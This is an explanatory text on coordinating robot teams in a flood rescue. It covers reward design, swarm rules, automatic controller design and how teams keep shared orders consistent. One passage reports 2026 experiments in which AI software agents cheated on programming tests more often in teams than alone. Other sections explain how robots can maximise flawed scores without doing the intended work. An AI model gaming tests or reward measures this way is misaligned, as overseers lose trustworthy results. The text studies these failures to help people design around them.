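The repair in the two-drone example works only if drone 1 is told that drone 2 has arrived at a. If drone 1's receiver fails, drone 2 still moves to a for its 0.4 points, but drone 1 calculates its score as if it were alone there and finds no gain in moving to b. Both drones then search a, and neither searches for the person in b.

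Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, call such a robot blind. It cannot observe the others' choices, though they can observe its own. If $m$ of $n$ robots are blind, marginal contribution guarantees

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{1+m},\,\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

of the best value in covering problems. One blind robot leaves a guarantee of a half, and two leave a third. Singh and colleagues then computed the best possible rule for teams of 15 and found that it did no better once even one robot was blind. The whole advantage of Gairing's rule over marginal contribution can therefore disappear with a single radio.

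The loss was smaller for another objective, in which each extra robot at a site adds something, but less than the one before. With this objective, robots that kept the rule designed for full communication came close to the best possible guarantee, no matter how many were blind. A designer with such an objective may not need to predict which robots will lose contact. In some networks, though, the robots may have no equilibrium to reach, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

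Reaching an equilibrium can also take time, even when every robot sees the others. Robots that change their choices one at a time always reach one, because each improvement raises a single shared quantity that cannot rise forever. In the table, this quantity goes from 1 to 1.4 to 2 as the two drones leave the top row. But if two drones are both at a and both could go to b, they may switch at the same moment, find each other at b and switch back. To avoid this, they have to take turns, or at least not always move together.

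Gairing notes that finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard when block values are arbitrary, but in Paccagnan and Marden's simulations, 100 data stores choosing which files to keep reached one after five or six rounds on average and never needed more than 11. Drones could run that many rounds by radio before take-off, but they would have to start again whenever somebody reported new people.

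### Learning from a difference

So far we have assumed that the robots know what each option is worth. Often they have to learn this by trial and error. Each robot's local objective must then also give it a clear signal about its own behaviour.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from 1999, gives an early account of one solution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes simulated agents that each choose a night of the week to go out, where the value of a night depends on how many attend. Each agent's reward is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with that agent held in a fixed state. Researchers now call this the difference reward:

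$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $z$ describes what all the robots did, $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without robot $i$, and $G$ is the team's reward. This is the same idea as marginal contribution, but with a different name and purpose.

The idea comes from Wolpert and Tumer's theory of collectives, in which a local reward should have two properties. The first is alignment, which means that if only one robot changes its behaviour, its reward rises exactly when the team's does. The difference reward is aligned because $G(z_{-i})$ doesn't depend on what robot $i$ does, so any change in $D_i$ equals the change in $G$.

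The second property is learnability, which is how much a robot's reward depends on its own actions compared with everyone else's. If 30 drones all receive $G$, the reward is perfectly aligned but hard to learn from. A drone may make a good turn just as several others make bad ones, and its reward falls. Subtracting $G(z_{-i})$ removes much of the noise caused by the other drones' actions.

A reward based only on the robot's own results is the easiest to learn from, but it may not be aligned with the team's goal. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) gives a simple example. Two rovers have to observe two sites, and each gets a higher reward the nearer it is to a site. The first rover has enough fuel to reach either site, but the second can reach only the site closest to the first rover. If the first rover follows its reward to that site,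 neither rover observes the other site.

*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) compared the three kinds of reward in simulation. Ten rovers had 15 steps to observe sites of different value. At each step, the team earned each site's value divided by the squared distance to the closest rover, with a lower limit on the distance. A small neural network steered each rover, and an evolutionary search varied the networks and discarded the worst scorers.

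Rovers with the selfish reward improved quickly at first and then stopped, while those with the team reward improved slowly and eventually overtook them. Rovers with the difference reward did best by a wide margin, and across the experiments Agogino and Tumer report gains of up to 600% over the team reward. The difference reward also performed best when there were 30 rovers and the sites moved between trials.

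A follow-up, Agogino and Tumer's *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (2005), gave 30 rovers unreliable steering and 100 randomly placed sites. Rovers with the selfish reward got worse as they learned, probably because several kept crowding around the same sites. Computing the difference reward exactly requires the position of every other rover, so Agogino and Tumer also tried a version that used only the positions of nearby rovers, about 3% of that information. This version still did well, and when the sites stayed in place it beat the exact one because it was easier to learn from.

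Both papers also print a shorter formula for the difference reward, which gives the closest rover a site's full value without subtracting what the next-closest would have collected. If the simulations used that formula, the reward was not perfectly aligned, because a rover could gain by moving slightly closer than another rover to a valuable site while leaving a less valuable one unobserved. The comparison with the other two rewards would still hold, but it would apply to a slightly different reward from the one in the theory.

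Alignment stops robots from harming the team one at a time, but it also doesn't get them out of a situation that takes two moves to improve. In the two-drone example, marginal contribution is perfectly aligned and can still leave the team with one person found, because no single move improves the result. The rule with 0.4 points is misaligned, since it lets drone 2 raise its own score with a move that finds nobody, but that move gets the team unstuck.

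### Splitting one reward among many learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, robots practise in a simulator and a program adjusts their behaviour to raise a reward, often a single number for the whole team. The difference reward is one way to divide the credit among the robots, but somebody has to work out what would have happened without each one.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) tested this on simulated rovers that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. With exact difference rewards, the rovers always learned to do well. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the rovers fell short of the best performance but still did better than those trained with COMA, an established method that estimates each robot's effect on long-run reward. A network that fits its training situations too closely can give wrong estimates in new ones, and each robot then learns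 from the difference between two wrong estimates.

A common alternative is to learn a separate value for each robot's options and combine them into an estimate for the team. The simplest method, value decomposition, adds them up:

$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_n) = Q_1(a_1) + \dots + Q_n(a_n).$$

After training, each robot picks the option to which it assigns the highest value, without a central program. QMIX, a more flexible method, replaces the sum of the robots' values with a learned function that never falls when one robot's value rises.

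Both methods can fail when a robot's best choice depends on another's. Suppose two robots can lift a fallen tree off the hospital road together, for a team reward of 10. If only one lifts, the tree rolls and blocks more of the road, for a reward of −10. If both wait, the reward is 0. Lifting is better than waiting if the partner lifts and worse if the partner waits. Neither method can represent this with one fixed value for lifting and one for waiting, because the action with the higher value has to be better in both cases.

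This can spoil what the robots learn. Suppose that early in training, each robot lifts a fifth of the time, more or less at random. For its partner, lifting then earns $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 10 = -6$ on average, while waiting earns $0.2 \times (-10) = -2$. With values that add up, both robots learn to wait, and they keep waiting beside a tree they could have moved. Lifting is better only if the partner lifts more than a third of the time. The robots could also solve the problem by announcing their intentions, because each robot's values can then depend on what its partner has announced.

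When a robot arrives alone at a tree that takes two to move, its difference reward is zero, the same as if it had stayed away. Researchers still use this kind of task as a hard test. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), several rovers have to observe a site together before it counts, and the team gets its reward only at the end of each trial.

### A good split of the wrong reward

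Every method here takes the team's reward, $G$, as given. If $G$ measures the wrong thing, a well-designed local reward helps the robots maximise it faster.

The function in the rover simulations shows how easily this could happen. It rewards the team again at every step for a site that a rover is already watching, which may be right for a site that keeps changing. But if somebody reused the function for the flood and entered each person as a site, a drone that hovered above one person for 15 steps would score as much as a drone that somehow reached a new person at every step, and it would lose no time travelling. Each drone's difference reward would reflect this scoring, so the drones could learn to find one person each and stay there.

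In one experiment, Agogino and Tumer lowered a site's value each time the closest rover observed it. In the flood example, the same rule would reduce the reward for hovering, but it could also make drones leave before they had confirmed a sighting.

The software agents in the 2026 experiments on reward hacking, which cheated on programming tests more often in teams than alone, exploited the same kind of flawed measure. The objective was working code, but the written standard they followed measured whether the code passed tests. The agents weren't learning from a reward during the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often trained robots would do the same.

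During training, a designer can track a second measure that the robots never receive as a reward, such as the number of different people found. If the reward keeps rising while that number stays flat, the robots have probably found a way to score without helping. This check works in a simulator, where the program knows everyone's location. In a real flood nobody has that information, so the operator would see only the rising reward.

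## Swarms whose robots follow rules and represent no goal

A robot can do useful work by following local rules, without a reward to maximise or a subtask to complete. Biologists have proposed such rules to explain how ants divide their work, and engineers have used one of them in robots.

### Dividing work by thresholds

Suppose all the flood robots can sense how much debris lies on the hospital road. This amount is the stimulus, $s$. Each robot has a threshold, $\theta$, and every minute an idle robot starts clearing debris with probability

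$$T_\theta(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\theta^2}.$$

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, use this formula for insects. With $\theta = 4$ and $s = 2$, the probability is $4/(4+16) = 0.2$. When the stimulus reaches 4, it is $16/(16+16) = 0.5$. Robots with other thresholds respond sooner or later:

| Stimulus | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 8 |
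|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The robot with threshold 2 will usually start first. If it keeps up with the debris, the stimulus falls and the others mostly carry on searching. If it can't keep up, the stimulus rises and the less sensitive robots join in. No robot announces a job or compares bids.

The rule also compensates for lost robots. Suppose six robots have threshold 4, each working robot stops with probability 0.2 per minute, and enough debris arrives to keep three robots busy. On average, half the robots must be working, so each idle robot must also start with probability 0.2 per minute, which happens at a stimulus of 2. If two robots break down, three of the remaining four must be working on average. With three working robots for every idle one, the starting probability must rise to 0.6, and the stimulus settles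 at about 4.9. If only three robots were left, they could never keep up, because each would still stop now and then.

In *The call of duty*, Krieger and Billeter (2000) tested a simpler version on real robots. Each robot left the nest to collect food when the nest's energy fell below that robot's threshold. The thresholds had to differ, because robots with the same threshold would all leave at once. Teams of three, six and nine robots kept the nest's energy stable.

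Theraulaz and colleagues also let a worker's threshold for a task fall while the worker does the task and rise while it doesn't. In a simulation with two tasks, five identical workers became three specialists in one task and two in the other. The three spent about 55% of their time on their main task and the two spent about 80% on theirs, so both tasks got about the same total work.

When thresholds change, a swarm's past affects how it divides its work. In a simulation of 100 workers, Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. When the specialists had been gone for more than 1,700 time units, other workers had begun to take over the task. After more than 3,700, those workers tended to keep it when the specialists returned. A flood team with this rule could divide its work differently after a long radio failure, even though nobody had changed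 its program.

The evidence that ants work this way is mixed. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998) showed that fixed thresholds could account for earlier observations of ant colonies. But Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked ants in 120 colonies and found patterns that the simple model could not reproduce. When they mixed two genetic types in one colony, the types behaved more alike than they did in separate colonies, whereas the model predicted that they would diverge. The model fitted the data only after the researchers let ants differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demanded. Robots follow the threshold rule because engineers program them to, but they too can differ in efficiency.

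The rule also needs a stimulus that robots can sense and that falls when they do the work. Debris provides one, but a person behind a curtain may not. A designer could use the time since a robot last visited each block, but the robots could keep that time short without finding anyone.

### Working backwards from a wanted behaviour

Running a rule to see what a swarm does is fairly easy, but finding a rule that produces a particular behaviour is much harder. For example, Vega and Nowzari's circling robots can respond only to whether another robot is ahead. The robots' rule doesn't describe a circle, so someone who wanted the robots to circle would have little reason to try it.

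Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) reported in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* that there was no general method for deriving each robot's behaviour from the desired behaviour of the group. Designers usually wrote a rule, watched the swarm and adjusted the rule. Some had used equations for the average number of robots doing each activity, but most such methods relied on strong assumptions and suited only particular tasks.

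Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2022) mix robots whose rules researchers already understand, instead of inventing a new rule. Nanowerk's *Teaching robots to be team players with nature* (2022) describes their example of a swarm that guards a building. The user might want 80% of the robots inside by day and 30% inside at night. The user expresses this preference as a probability distribution over the possible ways to divide the swarm, with a peak at each of the two splits. The designer then combines groups of robots with different rules so that the whole swarm approximates the distribution.

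The threshold rule shows in simplified form why mixing helps. Suppose a designer wants about three of ten robots to respond at a stimulus of 2 and about seven at a stimulus of 8. No single threshold will do this, because one that gives three responses at 2 gives almost nine at 8. But five robots with threshold 2 and five with threshold 8 give averages of 2.8 and 7.2. The designer can calculate these averages by adding up the robots' probabilities because each robot responds separately, but the calculation is harder when robots react to one another.

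Valentini and colleagues developed the method for task allocation and planned to extend it to other behaviours. The user's distribution specifies how often each split should occur, but not when. For more robots to be inside by day, some rules would also have to respond to daylight or a clock.

The 80% figure need not appear in any robot's program, since it can come from the mix of robots. An engineer who inspected the robots one at a time might find nothing wrong, even if half the robots of one type had broken down and the swarm no longer divided itself as the user wanted.

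### Letting a program search for the rule

In automatic design, a person defines a score for the whole swarm's performance, and an optimisation program searches for robot software that raises it. Francesca and colleagues compared this with human design on 20 small wheeled robots in an arena of about five square metres. Five doctoral researchers each invented a two-minute task and a score for it, without knowing which design methods the experiment would compare. The tasks included gathering in a shelter with a single entrance and forming a connected network that covered as much ground as possible.

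A method called Vanilla built each program from 12 ready-made parts. Six were behaviours, such as moving towards other robots or stopping, and six were conditions for switching between them, such as black floor under the robot. EvoStick, a more traditional method, evolved a neural network with 50 adjustable numbers. The five researchers also designed software for one another's tasks, once with no restrictions and once using only Vanilla's parts, with four hours each time.

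One small program made from these parts has two behaviours. The robot moves towards other robots until the floor under it is black, and then stops. It moves off again if the floor turns grey. Otherwise, it moves off with probability 0.25 at each step, and there are ten steps a second. A reader might guess that the robots should gather on black floor, but the program doesn't specify how many should gather there or why.

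Programs could have up to four behaviours, with up to four conditions for leaving each, which makes 20 places to fill. There are $6^{20}$, or about 3.7 million billion, ways to fill them, though many amount to the same program. Vanilla could use 200,000 simulated runs for its search. It generated programs at random, tested them on one simulated case after another and dropped any that did significantly worse than another program. A later method, Chocolate, used the same parts but then generated new programs similar to those that remained.

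Across the five tasks, the researchers did best when they had to use Vanilla's parts. Vanilla came next, ahead of both EvoStick and the researchers' unrestricted programs. The researchers had expected to do better without the restriction. In a second experiment, Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the researchers who used Vanilla's parts.

All the designers worked only in simulation, and many of their programs did worse on real robots. The drop was largest for EvoStick. In a task where robots had to cover a white square and line the edge of a black circle, at least one of the two had no robots in four of EvoStick's ten real runs. Francesca and colleagues think restricted programs transfer better because a more flexible program can fit details of the simulator that don't hold in the real world. The unrestricted human programs also transferred worse than those built from the parts.

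The result is strong evidence that a program can search this design space well, but weaker evidence about human designers in general, because only one person applied each human method to each task. These designers had about two years' experience in the field and could not test on real robots. Later automatic methods address missions with several stages. Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions* describes a method that treats each task in a sequence as a separate criterion for the search.

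### Learning the score from demonstrations

Somebody still has to write the score. Gharbi and colleagues tried to remove this step by having a program infer the score from examples of final positions, as in their experiment with three black circles. Their method, Demo-Cho, works in a loop:

1. It runs a random controller and records where the robots finish.
2. It looks for weights that score the human examples above the swarm's own results so far.
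3. Chocolate designs a controller that does well under the new score.
4. Demo-Cho adds that controller's results to the comparison and returns to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

On four missions in simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as Chocolate and EvoStick, which were given the original scores, but it used 50 times as many simulated runs. All three methods did worse on real robots, and learning from demonstrations didn't seem to make the drop in performance larger.

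In a shelter mission, the inferred score gave the most weight to the robot sixth farthest from the shelter. Gharbi and colleagues suggest this was because five robots commonly ended up outside. This common shortfall may therefore have become part of the goal, with less reward for bringing in the last few robots.

Final positions also leave out what happened earlier. Two of the missions rewarded robots for gathering quickly. The examples couldn't show speed, but Demo-Cho did well on both missions anyway. For the flood team, a picture of a clear hospital road at noon would look the same whether the road had been clear all morning or for one minute.

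The researchers could judge Demo-Cho because they had the original scores, which a user who can only give examples would lack. Gharbi and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a swarm's behaviour resembles the examples, perhaps holding some back for the test.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) uses demonstrations from people who control the swarm through a purpose-built tool, and from controllers that a program has already trained. One program learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the swarm's behaviour, while the robots' controller is adjusted to make the two harder to tell apart. The designer doesn't have to define a score, but unlike Demo-Cho, this approach normally produces no short list of weights that an engineer could inspect.

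### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Even an expert can write a score that doesn't match the goal. In one task in Francesca and colleagues' experiment, robots had to gather on a black circle, and the score added up the number of robots there at every moment. Ten robots that stay on the circle for the full two minutes score as much as 20 that all arrive halfway through. If the designer wants the whole swarm together at the end, a swarm with half its robots missing can score just as well.

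The original score for spreading out while avoiding three black circles has a less obvious gap. It measures the average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot that is not on a circle, so the only penalty for a robot on a circle is that it doesn't count towards coverage. If three of the 20 robots stood on the circles and the other 17 spread out evenly, the average distance would grow by about 1.5 centimetres. Francesca and colleagues treated differences of a few centimetres on this task as small.

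Gharbi and colleagues used the same measure to judge the swarm whose inferred score rewarded robots for standing on the circles. The swarm's good result therefore doesn't show that its robots stayed off the circles. The researchers also watched the swarm and thought its behaviour made sense, which is useful evidence because the measure could have missed the problem.

In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (2024), 20 robots had to find the brightest part of an arena, and their score was the average brightness at their positions. The score could reach its maximum only if all the robots were stacked on one spot. It also didn't distinguish robots that found the light together from robots that found it alone. A designer who wanted cooperation, perhaps because a single robot's sensor is unreliable, could therefore get a high-scoring swarm in which each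 robot searches alone.

### The same rules in a different place

A swarm's behaviour can change even if its score was right and nobody alters its rules. When Krieger and Billeter increased their team to 12 robots, the nest's energy fell steadily instead of staying stable. Crowding may have been the cause, since robots that block one another use energy without bringing in food. The threshold formula has no term for crowding. *Adaptive foraging for simulated and real robotic swarms* cites earlier work in which higher thresholds reduced this interference and lower ones helped robots adapt. A threshold that works for six robots may therefore be too low for 12.

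Too few robots in an area can also change the result. If Vega and Nowzari's robots start so far apart that none detects another, each keeps turning the same way and drives in its own small circle, so the robots don't form a ring even though they follow the same rule.

Sensors also change how a swarm behaves. Francesca and colleagues' robots estimated their distance from one another with a device whose readings varied with battery level and lighting. This may explain why their networks covered less ground in reality than in simulation. In the flood, a robot that stops on black floor might also stop on wet tarmac.

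Other robots can be part of the environment too. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, a program designed "shepherd" robots to move a group of "sheep" robots. The program had no access to the sheep's rules, but its shepherds exploited the way the sheep moved. If somebody later changed how the sheep responded, the shepherds might drive them to the wrong place.

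In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call finding the rules for one behaviour a puzzle, and finding a design method for many behaviours a problem. They call designing large swarms for the real world "a mess", because the difficulties depend on one another and designers can't solve them separately. Most automatic methods, they note, still treat the swarm as a closed system, which doesn't fit a setting like a flooded district.

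### Emergence and the observer

Researchers call what these swarms do emergent, but they disagree about whether emergence is a fact about the robots or depends on who is watching. Vega and Nowzari argue that it depends on the observer. They give four explanations for what looks like six robots moving evenly round a circle:

| What produces the circle | Their classification |
|---|---|
| The six are parts of one rotating object | No emergence |
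| Outside forces carry each one round separately | Nominal emergence |
| Each robot reacts to whether it detects another | Weak emergence |
| Each robot steers by a target and its neighbours | Weak emergence |

Some researchers hold that emergence depends only on an observer's resolution (the finest detail the observer can distinguish) and scope (what the observer counts as part of the system). A closer look might reveal that the six are parts of a merry-go-round. But Vega and Nowzari point out that looking closer wouldn't tell the other three cases apart, so the observer also has to know how the robots work inside.

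In *Demystifying Emergent Intelligence and Its Effect on Performance In Large Robot Swarms*, Harwell, Lowmanstone and Gini derived a randomised method of task allocation to measure the "emergent intelligence" of swarms that divide up their own work. Vega and Nowzari object that mathematical accounts of emergence usually leave something vague, such as how to measure resolution.

Vega and Nowzari do measure how circular the formation is, by taking the difference between the largest and smallest distances from the centre and dividing it by the smallest. A perfect circle scores zero. In one simulation, the robots took about 100 seconds to form a circle by this measure. The disagreement is therefore about the process that produces the circle, not whether the robots form one.

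By Vega and Nowzari's own definitions, nominal and weak emergence differ in whether one robot's movement depends on the others. An experimenter could test this by removing a robot to see whether the others change course. The result wouldn't depend on who was watching, so the example doesn't show that emergence is subjective either. Their argument is stronger when it is about an observer having to decide which behaviour matters. By their measures, the six robots are both "milling", because they move in a circle, and "diffusing", because they are evenly spaced.

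### Whose goal it is

A designer can have a goal for a swarm whose robots have none, but it is less clear whether the swarm itself has one. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) describes cooperative swarms whose members "unknowingly work towards a common goal". On this view, a swarm that gathers as much food as it can is pursuing that goal, even though no robot can perceive the total gathered. Garattoni's doctoral thesis describes TS-Swarm, a swarm that works out the order of a set of tasks during the mission. He calls this a simple form of planning by the group, although each robot only reacts to events and has no information about the sequencing problem.

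One reasonable test for a goal is whether the swarm restores something after a disturbance. If a tree falls on the hospital road, the stimulus in a threshold swarm rises and more robots work until the stimulus falls again. The swarm passes the test, but so would a thermostat, so the standard is low. By this test, the swarm's goal is also a low stimulus rather than the clear road the designer wanted. If the robots pushed branches into a dip where their cameras couldn't detect them, the stimulus would fall just as far, but an ambulance could still get stuck.

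Sometimes even the designer has no particular behaviour in mind. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, an evolutionary search selects robots for how well they predict their own sensor readings, regardless of what the group does as a result. This removes the risk of a misspecified task score, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is useful.

The difference matters most to an operator when the objective changes. If the hospital evacuates at noon, a threshold swarm contains no instruction about the hospital that the operator could delete. The operator could load a new program or raise the thresholds for clearing debris. Raising a threshold from 4 to 40 would reduce the chance that an idle robot starts at a stimulus of 4 from 50% to 1%. But the change would have to reach every robot, including those out of radio range.

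## Keeping every robot's copy of the goal the same

If each robot stores the order itself, the operator can withdraw it with one message instead of loading a new program. But a team of six then has six copies of the order, and the message may reach only some of the robots. Well before anyone gave robots written orders, artificial intelligence researchers worked out what obligations team members have to one another when their goal is achieved, impossible to achieve or no longer wanted.

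### Commitments that end only when everyone has heard

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Signs and rules coordinate drivers in traffic, but nobody would call those drivers a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains why two drivers don't form a convoy just by each intending to drive in one. In its example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his goal is impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may see B pull over with engine trouble, conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

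Their remedy is a joint commitment, which depends on mutual belief. For a robot, a belief is just something in its records. A belief is mutual if every member has it, every member believes that every member has it, and so on without end. A jointly committed team mutually believes that the goal is not yet achieved and that every member wants it. Until the members mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they also mutually believe that each of them is in one of two states:

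- still pursuing the goal; or
- privately aware that it is achieved or impossible, and trying to let the whole team know.

A robot that loses touch with its partners therefore has to carry on. Levesque and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since the robot persists even if it has reason to think a partner is coming to call off the effort. They argue that the partner is committed to telling the robot, and that the joint effort would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. But they assume that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually, and they set aside cases where communication is impossible.

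### Sharing a method and a reason

Robots with the same goal can still get in each other's way. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) describe a SharedPlan, which requires team members to also agree on a method, though it may be incomplete at first. Each member must intend the whole activity to happen and the others to succeed at their parts, and each part needs its own plan.

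In their example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the starter, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They have to agree on how to make the dessert, but Dan doesn't need Kate's recipe for the starter unless they both need the same pan at once. This standard requires little communication, which suits robots with little radio time. A robot searching block 9 needs to know that another robot is searching block 12, but it doesn't need to know that robot's route unless they need the same street.

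Both theories define teamwork through the beliefs and intentions of individual members. Neither includes a separate team memory for the goal, so preserving the goal means keeping the members' copies the same.

A person can also hand over a task without the reason for it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) treat delegating a goal and adopting it as complementary attitudes, one held by each party. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) distinguishes several ways of adopting a task. An operator might tell a robot to push a fallen tree to the north kerb so that ambulances can pass. In literal help, the robot does exactly that. In critical help, it makes room for ambulances differently, perhaps by pushing the tree to the south kerb because a van is in the way. In hyper-critical help, it might leave the tree and go to somebody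 who is shouting, because the operator cares more about people.

A robot that has received only the task can give only literal help. But Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that a helper who changes its part of a plan on its own can ruin the rest. This could happen if a second robot is working at the south kerb. They add that when a person delegates part of a plan and lets the helper choose the method, the two may carry out a plan "that nobody knows fully".

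The reason for a task also helps determine when it should end. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, a team can tie its goal to a reason and drop the goal once members mutually believe the reason no longer holds. A robot that stores "search block 20 because people may be there" could conclude from a rescue crew's report that the search is pointless, and tell the others.

### The helicopters that kept waiting

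Programmers of simulated military helicopters ran into these problems in exercises in 1995 and 1996. Each helicopter had its own pilot program, with special rules for coordination, such as one that made a scout report back after scouting. These rules worked for two or three helicopters but failed as the teams grew and the missions became more complex. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine breakdowns and describes STEAM, the system he built in response. Six of them show the range:

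| Breakdown | How STEAM deals with it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving its company behind | A pilot must tell the team before ending a team activity |
| The only scout crashed, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The others infer that scouting is impossible and fly home |
| One pilot processed its orders early and left without the rest | Nobody starts until everyone has confirmed |
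| The orders gave nobody the job of scouting, so the company waited | A capable subteam volunteers |
| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, and the company planned a needless detour | The pilot must announce that the detour is now irrelevant |
| Two companies shared a radio channel, and one lost its commander's first message | The leader repeats the message until the others answer |

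The old programs represented only what each pilot was doing, not that the whole company was waiting for a scout, so the crash gave the waiting pilots no reason to change anything. In STEAM, every pilot has its own copy of the team's goals and activities, including whose work each activity depends on. Scouting needs both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them, so it becomes impossible if every scout is lost and no other helicopter can take over. A fight can continue as long as one helicopter can still fight.

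All nine breakdowns disappeared. Tambe reused the 283 teamwork rules unchanged for a second kind of mission, in which helicopters escorted troop transports. He reused only 38% of them in simulated football, where the players were poor at recognising what their teammates were doing. An explicit team goal is less useful to a robot that cannot tell whether the others are still working on it.

Telling everyone everything is expensive, so STEAM's pilots send a message only if

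$$\tau\,C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the others don't already have the news, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of their acting without it, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Pilots flying together in clear weather don't announce that they have passed a landmark, because the others can see it and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, since a mistake about tanks would be costly even if the others have probably seen them.

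Tambe compared this rule with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless one that hardly did. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle. It completed one transport mission with only one or two messages when everything went to plan, but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

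### A cancelled search

STEAM's calculation assumes that messages arrive, and Tambe leaves unreliable channels to later work. In the flooded district, some messages won't.

At 10:00, the operator cancels the search of block 20 because a boat crew has evacuated everyone there. The two drones and ground robots A and B receive the message. Ground robots C and D don't, because they are behind a tall building. C is searching block 20, and D will join it after finishing block 21.

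Under a joint commitment, the four robots in range stop planning for block 20 but still have to tell C and D. All four have this duty, so the team needs a rule to keep them from all setting off at once. A radio message is unlikely to get through. If it arrives only with probability $r$, Tambe's condition for sending it becomes $r\,\tau\,C_{mt} > C_c$. With a 2% chance of arriving and 30 minutes of work that would otherwise be wasted, a message saves an average of 0.6 minutes. If sending it uses the equivalent of one minute, the condition fails and C and D are not told, even though they need the news. Flying a drone within range of them may take ten minutes, but that is worthwhile if delivery is then almost certain.

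C carries on searching, as the theory requires. At 10:15, D finishes block 21 and joins C. The two robots can reach each other, so they compare their orders and find that the orders match, but they can't tell from this that both copies are out of date.

At 10:20, the drone gets through to D, but C is in a courtyard and misses the message, so D has to pass it on to C. C last changed its entry for block 20 at 10:18, when it finished a row of houses, while the cancellation dates from 10:00. If the robots settle differences by keeping the newer entry, D will discard the cancellation and start searching again. It could even pass the old order back to the drone, and the cancelled search would spread through the team. A safer design numbers the operator's orders separately from the robots' progress reports, so that order 8 replaces order 7 no matter when C last reported.

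In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues mention another solution, giving the commitment an expiry time. If the original order had been to search block 20 until 10:15 unless the operator renewed it, C would have stopped on its own and D would never have joined it. The other robots could have relied on this without exchanging messages, if all the clocks agreed. But a robot that missed a renewal because it was behind a building would abandon a search the operator still wanted. Expiry times are therefore better suited to work that is dangerous when the order is out of date, such as knocking down a wall, than to a search for people who may still be waiting.

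Even when the drone's message arrives, the team cannot reach full mutual belief over an unreliable link. D can acknowledge the message, but D doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and the drone would have the same doubt about any reply. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who must attack together or not at all. Cancelling a search doesn't require full mutual belief, because D can safely stop alone, but two robots about to lift a tree need more certainty than D does. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show that joint behaviour is possible without the endless levels of belief usually required, and propose a weaker condition tied to the members' actions.

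### What comparing records can repair

When a radio network splits, each half of the team may assign block 30 to one of its own robots. Once the halves reconnect, the two robots can compare bids, as in the bundle algorithm, and one gives up the block. Two robots with identical orders to search every block can also disagree about whether they have finished if one has an old map that doesn't show block 12 as searched. They can resolve this by exchanging dated observations.

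*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) uses a blockchain for this purpose. A blockchain is a record made of linked blocks of messages, and every robot stores a copy. Groups of robots that lose contact with each other add different blocks. When they meet again, they all keep the chain that took the most computing work, normally the longest, and messages found only in the other chain go back on a waiting list. A cancellation in the discarded chain would therefore survive, but it might take effect late.

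*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) uses a version of the blockchain that needs less computing power and requires a majority of the robots to agree on the record. In the flood team, only the four robots in range could confirm the cancellation. C and D couldn't confirm anything, but they would at least have a clue that something was wrong, because their own reports would stay unconfirmed while they were cut off.

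All these repairs depend on finding a difference between copies. If order 8 has reached none of the six robots, they all still have order 7, and comparing their records won't reveal the problem, however many times they do it or however many robots with order 7 are added. The correction has to come from the operator or from a robot observing something that contradicts the reason for the order. The same is true of an order that was wrong from the start, because a good consensus procedure will preserve the error in every copy.

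### Getting a new order to everyone

Most papers on exploration by several robots assume ideal communication, according to *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026). Some recent work tests unreliable communication. When *EgoSwarm*'s robots lost 30% of their messages and the rest arrived with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, their average success rate fell only from 72.2% to 66.7%.

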